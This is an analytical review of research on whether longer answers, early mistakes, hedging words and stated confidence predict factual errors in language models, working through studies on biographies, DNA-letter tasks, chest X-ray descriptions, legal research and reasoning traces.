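A model writing a biography can choose which facts to include and start with the easy ones. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) fixed the facts in advance. They wrote 3,000 factual questions on 600 topics and put each to 16 small open models twice, once alone and once in a single request with the other four questions on its topic. Almost every model was more accurate when it answered the questions one at a time. Because the facts were the same in both cases, the difference can't be due to longer answers including more obscure facts.

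Within the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five points per position. The model that drafted the questions may have tended to put basic facts first, which would explain some of the fall. Right and wrong answers also came in runs. The fifth answer was right 30% of the time overall but 57% of the time after four right answers. But half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so differences in accuracy between topics would be enough to produce such runs.

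### Tasks with one exact answer

Early errors look much more harmful in tasks with a single exact answer. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on their set of such tasks, SALT, which includes multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output and listing every animal in a passage. A program can mark each item in the answer (a number, letter or word) as right or wrong, so a checker's mistakes can't create a length effect.

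Models were more accurate early in an answer than late. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, about half of the later ones were right. This doesn't show that errors cause further errors, because a hard problem would produce both. To test this, the researchers edited the models' answers on one task, in which a model receives a string of DNA letters and writes the matching string, replacing A with T, T with A, C with G and G with C. They changed some of the letters already written, making right ones wrong or wrong ones right, and had the model write the next letter again. Each correct letter depends only on the input, so the edits didn't change the correct next letter.

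Corrupting letters lowered accuracy by 21 points on average, and correcting them raised it by 8. A 10-point change in the share of correct letters in the whole preceding answer moved the chance of a correct next letter in the same direction by about 3.7 points, after allowing for the last ten letters separately. The same change within the last ten letters moved it by about 1.9 points.

The researchers did not randomise length, but they estimated its effect after adjusting for how many earlier letters were right. The chance of a correct next letter fell by 43 percentage points between the start of the answer and the greatest length, and 95% of that fall came within about the first 67 letters. They conclude that accuracy depends mainly on whether the earlier text was correct, and that length adds a limited burden which levels off early. The effect of length is still large in their fitted curves,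 where a model that has made no mistakes so far has a 92% chance of getting the next letter right at the start of an answer and only about a 23% chance at the greatest length.

Skipped letters, which have no equivalent in writing biographies, could account for part of the length effect. SALT compares letters by position, so a model that skips one letter will get most of the later ones wrong even if it applies the rule perfectly.

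Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar pattern in simple arithmetic. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. To separate the effect of length from that of past mistakes, they edited the earlier totals so that a chosen share were wrong. Even when all the earlier totals were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so some of the decline came from length itself. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, and larger models were no more resistant. They suggest this happens because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

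The details of a task matter even within this family. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a written counter accurate, whereas Sinha's models lost track of the running total. Updating the counter only meant adding one, while updating the total took a lookup and a two-digit addition.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested whether correcting a model's first mistake prevents later ones. They asked three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B, 200 obscure factual questions and kept 111 answers in which the model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, replaced that fact with the correct one and let the model continue. As a control, they did the same with a different wrong fact.

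With the correct fact in place, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so this drop is not strong evidence that errors spread. On the 97 items where the model continued in both cases, 54.6% of answers had no later error after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the wrong one (p = 0.38). The sample is modest, and by a standard calculation the correct fact could still be up to about five points better. The continuations were equally long, with a median of 28 or 29 words, so the models did not avoid errors by writing less.

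When asked again from scratch, the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly. Their earlier text therefore can't often have kept them from an answer they would otherwise have got right, which is a popular explanation for such cascades. Sadi and colleagues leave two explanations open. Any new fact may interrupt a story that the original mistake started, or the later errors may be separate inventions that happen to occur less often when the text changes.

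The way they chose the answers also makes some improvement likely. They kept only answers in which the model had elaborated on its mistake, and almost all of these contained further errors. A new continuation would probably contain fewer errors on average, whatever fact it started from.

The models might behave differently on facts they know. Sadi and colleagues built on 2024 work on "snowballing" errors by Zhang and colleagues, who used questions within the models' knowledge and found that models defended a wrong answer with claims they rejected when asked separately. Also, 72 of the 111 items came from ALLaM-2-7B, a small model. For Qwen3.6-27B, later errors did appear in fewer answers after the correct fact (3 of 14) than after the wrong one (7 of 14), but the sample is too small to settle whether the correct fact helps.

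### How far differences of task explain the results

| Experiment | Where the right answer comes from | Change to the earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, biographies | The model's memory | One false detail in the first sentence |
| Sadi and colleagues, obscure questions | Memory, which usually lacks it | One wrong fact replaced by a right or wrong one |
| Amit and colleagues, DNA letters | The prompt | Many letters corrupted or corrected |
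| Sinha and colleagues, running totals | The prompt and the previous total | A chosen share of past totals made wrong |

A model can run out of facts about a minor actor, but this facts exhaustion has no role in the DNA task, because the prompt supplies all the letters. Copying a pattern is a much greater danger there, because fifty wrongly matched letters look like examples of a different rule, whereas a wrong birth date doesn't lead a model to get film titles wrong.

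The size of the change also differs. One false detail is a tiny part of a 60-claim biography, so even the effect found in the DNA task would make little difference to the whole text. This is a weaker explanation for the sentence right after the false detail, because about 14% of the claims before it had become false. At the DNA task's rate of 3.7 points for every 10 points of earlier error, that sentence's precision should have fallen by about 5 points, but it fell by only 0.5. Early errors seem to do less harm in biographies than in mechanical tasks, even after allowing for their number. Zhao and colleagues altered only the first sentence, so we don't know what happens in a biography where a third of the claims are already false.

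The results on context length conflict less than they seem to. Nearly all the harm in the DNA task occurred within the first 67 letters, while the shortest opening section in the biography experiment was 100 words. If biographies have a similar early decline, it would have ended before the experiment's first measurement. Such a decline could explain part of the drop between the first and second sentences, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to facts exhaustion, but not the gain from covering two topics, because those answers were the same length as the single-topic ones.

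Studies also disagree about reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and this disagreement is harder to resolve. Sinha and colleagues report that past mistakes did not affect these models, whereas Amit and colleagues found that reasoning models, like others, did worse after earlier errors. Amit and colleagues made no edits in that comparison, so difficult problems could have caused both the earlier and the later errors. A reasoning model may also work out the whole answer first and then copy it down, so a single mistake in the working could produce a cluster of errors in the final text. The reasoning model that Sadi and colleagues tested, Qwen3.6-27B, made fewer later errors after a substitution, but that comparison included only 19 of its answers.

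### Newer models and models with search

GPT-4o is now an old model, and its exact percentages should not be assumed to hold for its successors. If facts exhaustion is the main cause of its decline in precision, a model that knows more should be able to write more about a given person before its precision drops, though the drop should still appear for sufficiently obscure people. Zhao and colleagues call for tests on a wider range of models.

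Recent models can keep very long texts consistent. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used an automatic checker to find contradictions, such as a character whose name changes. GPT-5 averaged about 9,000 words and 0.09 detected contradictions per story. The true number is probably higher, since the checker found only 55% of the errors planted in a test set. Across models, contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length, so an extra thousand words added about as many late in a story as early on. The study measured consistency rather than truth, but the result fits the idea of facts exhaustion, because a model that invents its facts can't run out of them.

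In Tu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer unsupported claims when they had retrieved Wikipedia passages to work from, but the number still rose towards the end of the text. The same happened with PerplexityAI, which has built-in search. The researchers suspect that earlier errors led to later ones, but they did not test this by changing the earlier text. A model can also run out of retrieved material and write the rest from memory.

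In later work with retrieved documents, the size of the effect varied with the questions. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that longer answers had less support from the documents, with a correlation of −0.56 on SQuAD v2, a set of questions with very short answers. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, the correlation was −0.25 in 30 answers, which could easily be chance. A true fact that the model added from memory would also lower the support score.

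## Separating length from the question, the task and the model

Most evidence about length comes from answers to prompts that did not specify a length, so the difficulty of the question may be a confounder.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones. Its error rate is 10% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, regardless of answer length. It gives short answers to 90% of the easy questions and long answers to 90% of the hard ones.

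| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 wrong of 900 (10%) | 10 wrong of 100 (10%) |
| Hard questions | 50 wrong of 100 (50%) | 450 wrong of 900 (50%) |
| All questions | 140 wrong of 1,000 (14%) | 460 wrong of 1,000 (46%) |

In the whole collection, long answers are more than three times as likely to be wrong as short ones, and length has an AUROC of 0.69. Within only the easy questions or only the hard ones, its AUROC is 0.5. Someone deciding which of these 2,000 answers to check could still use length, because harder questions tend to get longer answers. But asking the model for shorter answers would not prevent any errors, and length would not help find errors in a batch of only hard questions.

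### Three kinds of question about a chest X-ray

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, showed 856 chest X-rays to six models. They asked each model to describe everything visible in the image, say whether a particular finding was present, and list conditions that could explain the image. A program searched the 15,408 answers for 12 findings, such as a collapsed lung, and compared the results with labels taken from radiologists' reports. Length predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.782.

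Five of the models write free text. Their error rates and average lengths depended heavily on the type of question. The AUROCs in the last column are for length within each type:

| Question | Error rate, five models | Average length in characters | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the findings | 82–97% | 1,229–2,084 | 0.645 |
| Is this finding present? | 21–65% | 187–396 | 0.449 |
| Give a diagnosis | 97–99% | 1,399–2,752 | 0.789 |

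Answers to the yes-or-no questions were short and often right, while answers to the other questions were long and usually wrong. Based on the study's error rates, sorting answers only by whether the question was yes-or-no would give an AUROC of about 0.82, better than length achieved. The same is true of some individual models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, for which length reached 0.898 but question type alone would give about 0.91.

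The 0.789 for diagnoses is weak evidence that length matters within one type of question, because the model is a confounder. The sixth model, BiomedCLIP, lists the labels that best match the image, in about 128 characters, rather than composing text. It produced roughly two thirds of the correct answers to the diagnosis question and only 14% of the wrong ones. Sorting these answers by whether they came from BiomedCLIP would give an AUROC of about 0.77, so length adds little beyond that.

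Wang and Li also grouped the images by the number of findings, from none to four or more. The AUROC for length stayed between 0.765 and 0.798 in every group. But each group still mixed all three question types and all six models, so the grouping controlled only for the number of findings. Differences between question types or models could still explain part of the result.

On the yes-or-no questions, length predicted errors slightly worse than chance. The correct answer was "yes" 79% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT answered "yes" by default, so both were wrong about 21% of the time. These errors depend on which finding the researchers asked about and have little to do with the length of the explanation.

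### What a 745-character warning would catch

Wang and Li suggest using length to flag answers for human review. Their best threshold, 745 characters, catches 68.7% of the wrong answers and correctly leaves 89.3% of the right ones alone. In 1,000 answers with the study's average error rate of about 72%, it would work like this:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 493 | 30 |
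| Not flagged | 224 | 253 |

About 94% of the flagged answers are wrong, but so are 47% of the unflagged ones, so a radiologist could not safely trust an answer just because it had no warning. Most of the missed errors are replies to yes-or-no questions or BiomedCLIP's lists of labels. Together they make up about 28% of all wrong answers, and nearly all of them are probably too short to trigger the warning.

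If that is so, the threshold would flag about 95% of the wrong descriptions and diagnoses from the other five models, but also about 83% of the right ones, so it would mainly be detecting the type of question. It would also raise many more false alarms where errors are rarer. If only 10% of answers were wrong and the threshold caught and passed the same shares, 42% of the flagged answers would be wrong. Those shares may be optimistic, because Wang and Li chose the threshold using the same answers they tested it on.

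The definition of an error also affects how well length predicts it. The program marked an answer wrong if it invented a finding or left out one that the radiologist had reported. Omissions made up 30% of all recorded failings. They are not false claims, and short answers are especially prone to them. They accounted for 58% of BiomedCLIP's failings, which helps explain why the shortest fifth of answers had a higher error rate (59%) than the next fifth (35%). Counting only invented findings would probably make length look like a better predictor, whereas separating the question types makes it look like a worse one, and the headline AUROC combines both effects.

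### When models that write more do better

Across models, longer answers can instead go with better performance. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 413 questions about US law and tools for searching the web and court decisions. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and an average of 9.4 criteria for each. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and its citations were verified. Models with longer average answers passed more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.7.

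Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer and passed 38.5% of the questions, while GPT-5.4-mini wrote about 350 and passed 12.6%. But GPT-5.5 passed 40.0% with about 990 words, and the lawyers' reference answers averaged 536. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that length tracks a model's underlying ability. In the sample of answers they read, much of the extra text was headings, background and discussion of points nobody disputed. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 13 models; by a standard calculation, it could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

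The scoring also favours long answers. A model fails if it omits a required point, but an extra false statement doesn't necessarily violate any criterion, so the pass rate is closer to a measure of factual recall than of factual precision.

A correlation between the averages of 13 models does not show whether any one model's longer answers are better than its shorter ones. Suppose a strong model writes 1,000 words on easy questions and 1,500 on hard ones, with error rates of 10% and 30%. A weak model writes 300 and 500 words, with error rates of 40% and 60%. Each model makes more errors in its longer answers, even though the model that writes more makes fewer errors overall. The legal questions could easily produce this pattern. The pass rate fell from 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria to 15.2% on those with 13 or more, and questions with more criteria probably need longer answers.

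### Grouping answers by length

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 measures of model uncertainty, with the answer's token count as a baseline. In one of their datasets, RAGTruth, people marked every passage of an answer that the supplied documents did not support. For Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, the token count beat every uncertainty measure, with an AUROC of 0.75. The share of answers with at least one marked passage rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

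Within each fifth, however, the token count was close to useless, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. This may look like the constructed example, where length predicted nothing once the questions were separated, but these groups are different. Sorting answers into groups by length removes most of the variation in length, so a low AUROC within each group is to be expected even if length is a perfectly good predictor. If the error rate rises in a straight line from the shortest answer in a group to the longest, then

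$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{12\,p\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the group's average error rate and $d$ is the rise from one end to the other. A steady rise that fits the figures for the shortest and longest fifths would give an AUROC of about 0.75 over all the answers and about 0.56 within an average fifth, almost exactly what Agnimo and colleagues found.

This result therefore does not show whether length is a proxy for something else. Grouping the answers by task would be more informative, because RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers to questions about a passage and descriptions of structured data. The rise might also occur only because longer answers contain more claims. If errors are independent and factual precision stays the same, an answer with a 27% chance of containing at least one error would have an 85% chance if it made six times as many claims.

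### Verbosity compensation

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, proposed that language models, like people, may talk around a question when they don't know the answer. They called this verbosity compensation and defined it as writing an answer that could be shorter without losing any meaning, despite an instruction to be concise. To make it easy to detect, they chose questions whose correct answers had at most three words and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose.

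The verbose replies took several forms. One model answered "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items. Another answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, but the correct answer was bunny costumes. Other replies repeated the question or added unrequested details.

The researchers tested 14 models on five sets of questions and scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. Concise replies scored about 12 points higher on average than verbose ones. The largest gap was for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers, where concise replies scored 55.8 and verbose ones 28.2. Verbose replies did better in 7 of the 70 model-dataset pairs, by up to 9.4 points. The scoring probably understates the gap, because it does not penalise extra words and a list of guesses can earn credit for including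 the right one.

Four models tested for uncertainty were also less certain when they wrote more. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because, when a model is unsure, no informative first word is much more probable than the rest, so the model picks a safe one, such as a word from the question. The answer can't end with that word, so the model has to keep writing.

However, this comparison uses replies to different questions. A hard question could make a model both uncertain and wrong, and may also lead to a longer reply for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, for example because the answer is awkward to state in three words. The short reference answers limit this problem but don't remove it. A stronger test would compare several replies to the same question.

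Later evidence on short answers offers little support for using length to predict error. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) uses answer length as a baseline on the same reasoning, that a model which doesn't know the answer will write a longer reply with less content. But in tests by Santilli and colleagues, length ranked last among the predictors when a language model judged correctness. The tests did not separate replies that were longer than necessary, so padding might still predict error even if raw length does not.

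### Longer working and wrong answers

The evidence is stronger for reasoning traces. A trace may contain failed attempts, checks and changes of approach, so its length may reflect trouble with a problem more directly than the length of an answer does.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong responses on six sets of mathematics problems. Wrong responses tended to be longer, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Responses close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, but the pattern also held among complete responses well below it, so it was not only due to long responses being cut off before reaching an answer. The pattern was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained on worked examples.

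Even when wrong answers are typically much longer than right ones, length can be an unreliable guide to individual answers. In *U-Space*, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one across four benchmarks, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. On one of these, the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the combined lengths also formed a second peak because the three models usually wrote traces of different lengths. A single token limit would tend to flag whichever model usually wrote more.

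How well length predicts error also depends on the kind of task. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight models and graded their final answers by exact match, so length could not bias the grading. Length predicted errors with AUROCs from 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics problems with open answers, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

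Part of that difference comes from guessing on multiple-choice tests, not from length. No feature of a model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B correctly answered 38.6% of one set of four-option science questions. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, about 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and even a perfect measure of what it knew would predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.735.

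Researchers disagree about whether training a model to reason makes length informative. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that it does. According to Althoubi, the paper found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models. The association remained after adjustments for problem difficulty and for a training rule that can itself lengthen wrong traces.

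Althoubi found no such difference on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The average AUROC was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it, and a model with no reasoning training had the highest value. He attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's use of knowledge and multiple-choice questions, on which length varies little. This seems plausible, since a model without a separate reasoning mode still writes out its steps when it solves a competition problem. Both findings could be right if the result depends on whether the text includes the working.

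Length can also account for why other measures predict errors. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in the output of one model, Qwen3-8B, on MATH-500. The count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807, but longer traces contained more of these words, and the AUROC fell to 0.474 after he removed the part of the count that length could explain.

It is less clear that a longer trace indicates lower model confidence. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), longer traces on science questions were associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) likewise found lower confidence estimates after longer traces in models that interpret images. But in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect of trace length on confidence was close to zero for most models, and its direction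 varied. Trace length may predict error in some models even though their expressed confidence doesn't change with it.

### Several attempts at the same question

A researcher can put one question to one model many times and sample traces of different lengths. If the wrong attempts are longer than the right ones, the difficulty of the question, the task, the subject and the model can't explain the difference, because they were the same for every attempt.

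Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, collected 20 attempts per question from four reasoning models. They discarded attempts that ran out of space, then compared the shortest trace for each question with the longest and with one chosen at random. On three sets of competition mathematics, the average accuracy was:

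| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

In all four models, the longest trace scored 12 to 19 points below a random one. The shortest trace scored 2 to 16 points above a random one, and in each model this gap was the smaller of the two. An unusually long trace is therefore stronger evidence of a wrong answer than an unusually short one is of a right answer. The three sets held only 30 problems each, so the exact gaps are uncertain. On 198 multiple-choice science questions, the shortest traces beat the longest by 8 to 13 points but beat random ones by at most 4, and for R1-670B they did no better than random ones.

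*ShorterBetter* (2025) compared the lengths of right and wrong attempts more directly, using 150 mathematics problems with 10 attempts each and keeping only problems on which a model had been both right and wrong. Wrong attempts were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one small model and 5,910 for another.

However, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked the attempts at each question by length and found that accuracy first rose and then fell as attempts got longer. Very brief attempts often left out reasoning the problem needed. Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions need longer traces. A trace of 10,000 tokens may therefore be short for one problem and long for another, and a person with only one answer can't tell which.

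Comparing attempts at the same question does not show whether longer reasoning causes mistakes or results from them. A model that has made a mistake might keep checking and backtracking because its results don't fit together, in which case cutting the trace short would leave the mistake in place.

### Testing length on a new collection of answers

Someone who wants to know whether length is useful in a particular setting can proceed as follows.

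1. Separate the answers by model, type of question and, if possible, difficulty, then measure the AUROC of length in each group. Don't form the groups by length. Compare the result for the whole collection with what the question type and the model's name predict by themselves. In HalluCXR, that check would have shown that question type did better than length.

2. Take a sample of the questions and put each to the same model perhaps 20 times. Keep the questions with both right and wrong answers, and pair every wrong answer with every right answer to the same question. If question $q$ has $w_q$ wrong answers and $r_q$ right ones, and the wrong answer is longer in $c_q$ of their pairs, counting ties as half, then

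$$\text{within-question AUROC} = \frac{\sum_q c_q}{\sum_q w_q\,r_q}$$

3. Choose a threshold for each model and question type, then apply it unchanged to new questions. Report how many errors it misses as well as how many it catches, along with the error rate among the answers it does not flag.

The within-question figure describes only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Even when the figure is near 0.5, length may still help in choosing which answers to check, because it may reflect how difficult the question is. The length threshold then depends on the mix of questions and may fail when that mix changes.

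The new set has to contain enough errors. If it has only 50 wrong answers and the threshold catches 69% of them, the true share could be 13 points higher or lower.

The test also has to be repeated for each new kind of question and each new model. In Althoubi's experiments, the AUROC of length was between 0.079 and 0.220 lower on other benchmarks than on MATH-500. He also combined six signals, including length, into one confidence score. When he fitted the score to one family of models and applied it to another, it usually still ranked answers fairly well, but its probabilities could be very inaccurate. In one case the calibration error was 3.5 times that of a score fitted to the second family, enough to make a threshold chosen on the first family unsafe for the second.

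## Judging an answer by its wording and layout

A length threshold can stop working when the model or the mix of questions changes. Wording seems a more direct guide, because phrases such as "I think" appear to signal uncertainty. How far a reader can rely on such wording depends partly on whether the model hedges spontaneously, hedges when instructed to mark its uncertainty, or gives a number such as "85% confident".

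### Spontaneous hedges in 1,169 answers

*Wrong with Confidence* examined the hedges that models add without being asked. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions. Each question had a full version and a version without its main referent. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", with the same correct answer.

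The shortened question doesn't specify which chief it refers to, so the best reply is usually a request for clarification. The models requested clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of these cases. They guessed in the rest, and the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% for the full questions to 52.0% for the shortened ones.

Two raters divided the answers between them and coded each one as hedged, qualified or assertive. The study's percentages imply roughly these counts:

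| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |
| All attempted answers | 518 | 651 | 44.3% |

Hedging helps predict errors, since hedged answers are wrong 64% of the time, compared with 44% for the whole collection. But someone who checked only the hedged answers would read 17% of the collection and find 25% of the errors, while checking the same number at random would find 17%. The unhedged answers would still be wrong 40.2% of the time, only four points below the overall rate.

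Hedges were also too rare to flag most of the errors. The models hedged 200 answers and got 518 wrong, so even if every hedged answer had been wrong, 318 errors would have had no hedge. The AUROC would then have been 0.69, compared with the actual 0.56.

The problem is clearest with the shortened questions. Of the wrong answers to them, 27.3% contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to the full questions, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.27). By the study's figures, about 35% of unhedged answers to full questions were wrong, compared with about 49% of unhedged answers to shortened ones. The model named the person or thing it had assumed, or noted that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions.

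### How much depends on the coding

The raters' middle category, "qualified", covered plain statements and also statements with words such as "likely" and "generally". Some of the 75.3% of wrong answers counted as unhedged therefore contained a mild hedge. The two raters agreed only moderately on wording at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They reread the definitions, scored the wording again, and then agreed on every answer that both had scored. This shows that they were applying the same rule, but another reader might classify some answers differently.

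In a larger correction before the analysis, the researchers relabelled 247 clarification requests and refusals as abstentions, with an AI model helping in the review. Both raters had been marking pure requests for clarification as wrong answers. This affects the hedging results because such a request can include a phrase like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". If all 247 replies had stayed in the data as hedged wrong answers, 49% of wrong answers would have contained a hedge and the AUROC would have been about 0.69. Two studies of hedging could disagree by that much just because one counts clarifying questions as errors.

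The study included no closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. The researchers told the models to give accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting. The five models also hedged their wrong answers at different rates. Gemma 4 31B left 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged and Nemotron 3 Super left 82.5%, so a closed model could easily fall outside that range.

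### When the instructions ask for doubtful words

Models might hedge more usefully if asked to. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, told 13 models to use an uncertainty word or phrase where they were unsure, with at most one per sentence. They didn't assume that "perhaps" indicates the same level of confidence in a model's answer as in a person's. A model's hedges would still be informative if it used each one consistently for the same level of confidence.

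To find out what a phrase meant to a model, they worked as follows:

1. The model answers a question, for example with "I think Marie Curie won the physics prize in 1903."
2. The researchers sample more answers to the same question, and another model judges how many of them contradict that sentence. If 2 out of 10 do, the confidence in the sentence is 0.8.
3. They average this confidence over every sentence in a dataset that contains "I think". The result is the meaning of "I think" for that model on that dataset.

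They then used these averages to estimate the confidence of new sentences. The typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, on new questions from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on a different dataset. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Someone who had learned how much confidence "probably" signals in GPT-5's trivia answers could be badly misled by the same word in a medical answer.

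The phrases were also hard to tell apart. Liu and Cohan measured how much a model's phrases varied within a dataset by dividing the standard deviation of their meanings by the average. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.08. Since confidence can't exceed 1, the standard deviation was at most 0.08, no larger than the typical error in reading a single sentence. Larger models tended to use each phrase more consistently but to distinguish less between phrases.

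For most models, a reader can learn much more from whether an answer contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains. Liu and Cohan tested whether phrases such as "probably" and "possibly" kept the same order of confidence across datasets. When they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 models. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

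This kind of confidence measures how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong date in every sample would score 1. Liu and Cohan found that phrases tied to higher confidence tended to appear in correct answers, but the confidence tied to a phrase also varied with the difficulty of the dataset. A phrase can therefore seem to signal accuracy when it mostly reflects easy questions.

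### Putting a known probability into words

A model might express its confidence poorly because it misjudges its own reliability, or because it is bad at putting any probability into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, isolated the second possibility by supplying the probabilities. Each prompt contained 100 simulated predictions, clustered around a value between 5% and 95%, as if a forecasting program had run 100 times. Nine models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4, chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the forecast was.

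When the researchers repeated each prompt ten times, the models generally chose the same phrase, but their choices did not follow the size of the numbers well. If a model called a 35% risk "likely" and a 65% risk "unlikely", the calibration score counted that as a violation of the model's own scale. The models could also describe the same probability differently depending on the setting, such as a flood, a cancer diagnosis or a gambling bet. Giving them the central value, instead of making them work it out from the 100 predictions, made them less sensitive to the setting but did not fix the miscalibration. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in choosing the words.

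The scoring may be somewhat harsh because it takes off points for phrases a model never uses. The seven likelihood phrases match a scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which "virtually certain" means at least 99%, so a model following that scale would be right never to use the phrase for a value of 95% or less. The models did worse at describing the certainty of a forecast, but that test was also demanding. For a prediction near 45%, the least certain forecasts had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points and the most certain about 1.6. All of these forecasts are fairly tight, and it isn't obvious which should be called "completely uncertain".

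### Confidence as a number

Confidence stated as a number is less vague than confidence stated in words, but it can be just as wrong. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite 2023 research by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported an average of 94% confidence in their own explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a similar problem in later chatbots that answered trivia questions and predicted football results.

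Developers can also use the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer, which doesn't appear in the answer itself. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* tested this measure on seven models with five sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers let each model write out its reasoning, added "So, the answer is", and recorded the probability of the option it picked. This probability separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60, about as weakly as spontaneous hedging did in *Wrong with Confidence*. This is partly because of lucky guesses, which no measure can detect. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 19 to 42 percentage points.

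The same paper gives evidence that hedges in a model's reasoning are an unreliable sign of doubt about its final answer. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" went with higher confidence in the chosen option, while phrases about checking and possible mistakes went with lower confidence. "Perhaps" often introduces an idea the model is about to try, so it may have little to do with how confident the model is at the end.

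The researchers argue that such expressions cause overconfidence, because the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank when they told models to avoid the five most strongly associated with confidence. But the gap also shrank for five of the seven models when they told the models to use those expressions. Since opposite instructions often had the same effect, the experiment is poor evidence that the expressions cause overconfidence.

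### The claim that wrong answers sound 34% more confident

According to a popular statistic, models are 34% more likely to use words like "definitely" when they are wrong. *AI Hallucinations Are Costing Businesses $67.4 Billion a Year*, a page by the marketing agency Four Dots, credits this to MIT researchers in January 2025. The page promotes the agency's product Suprmind, which has five models check one another's work.

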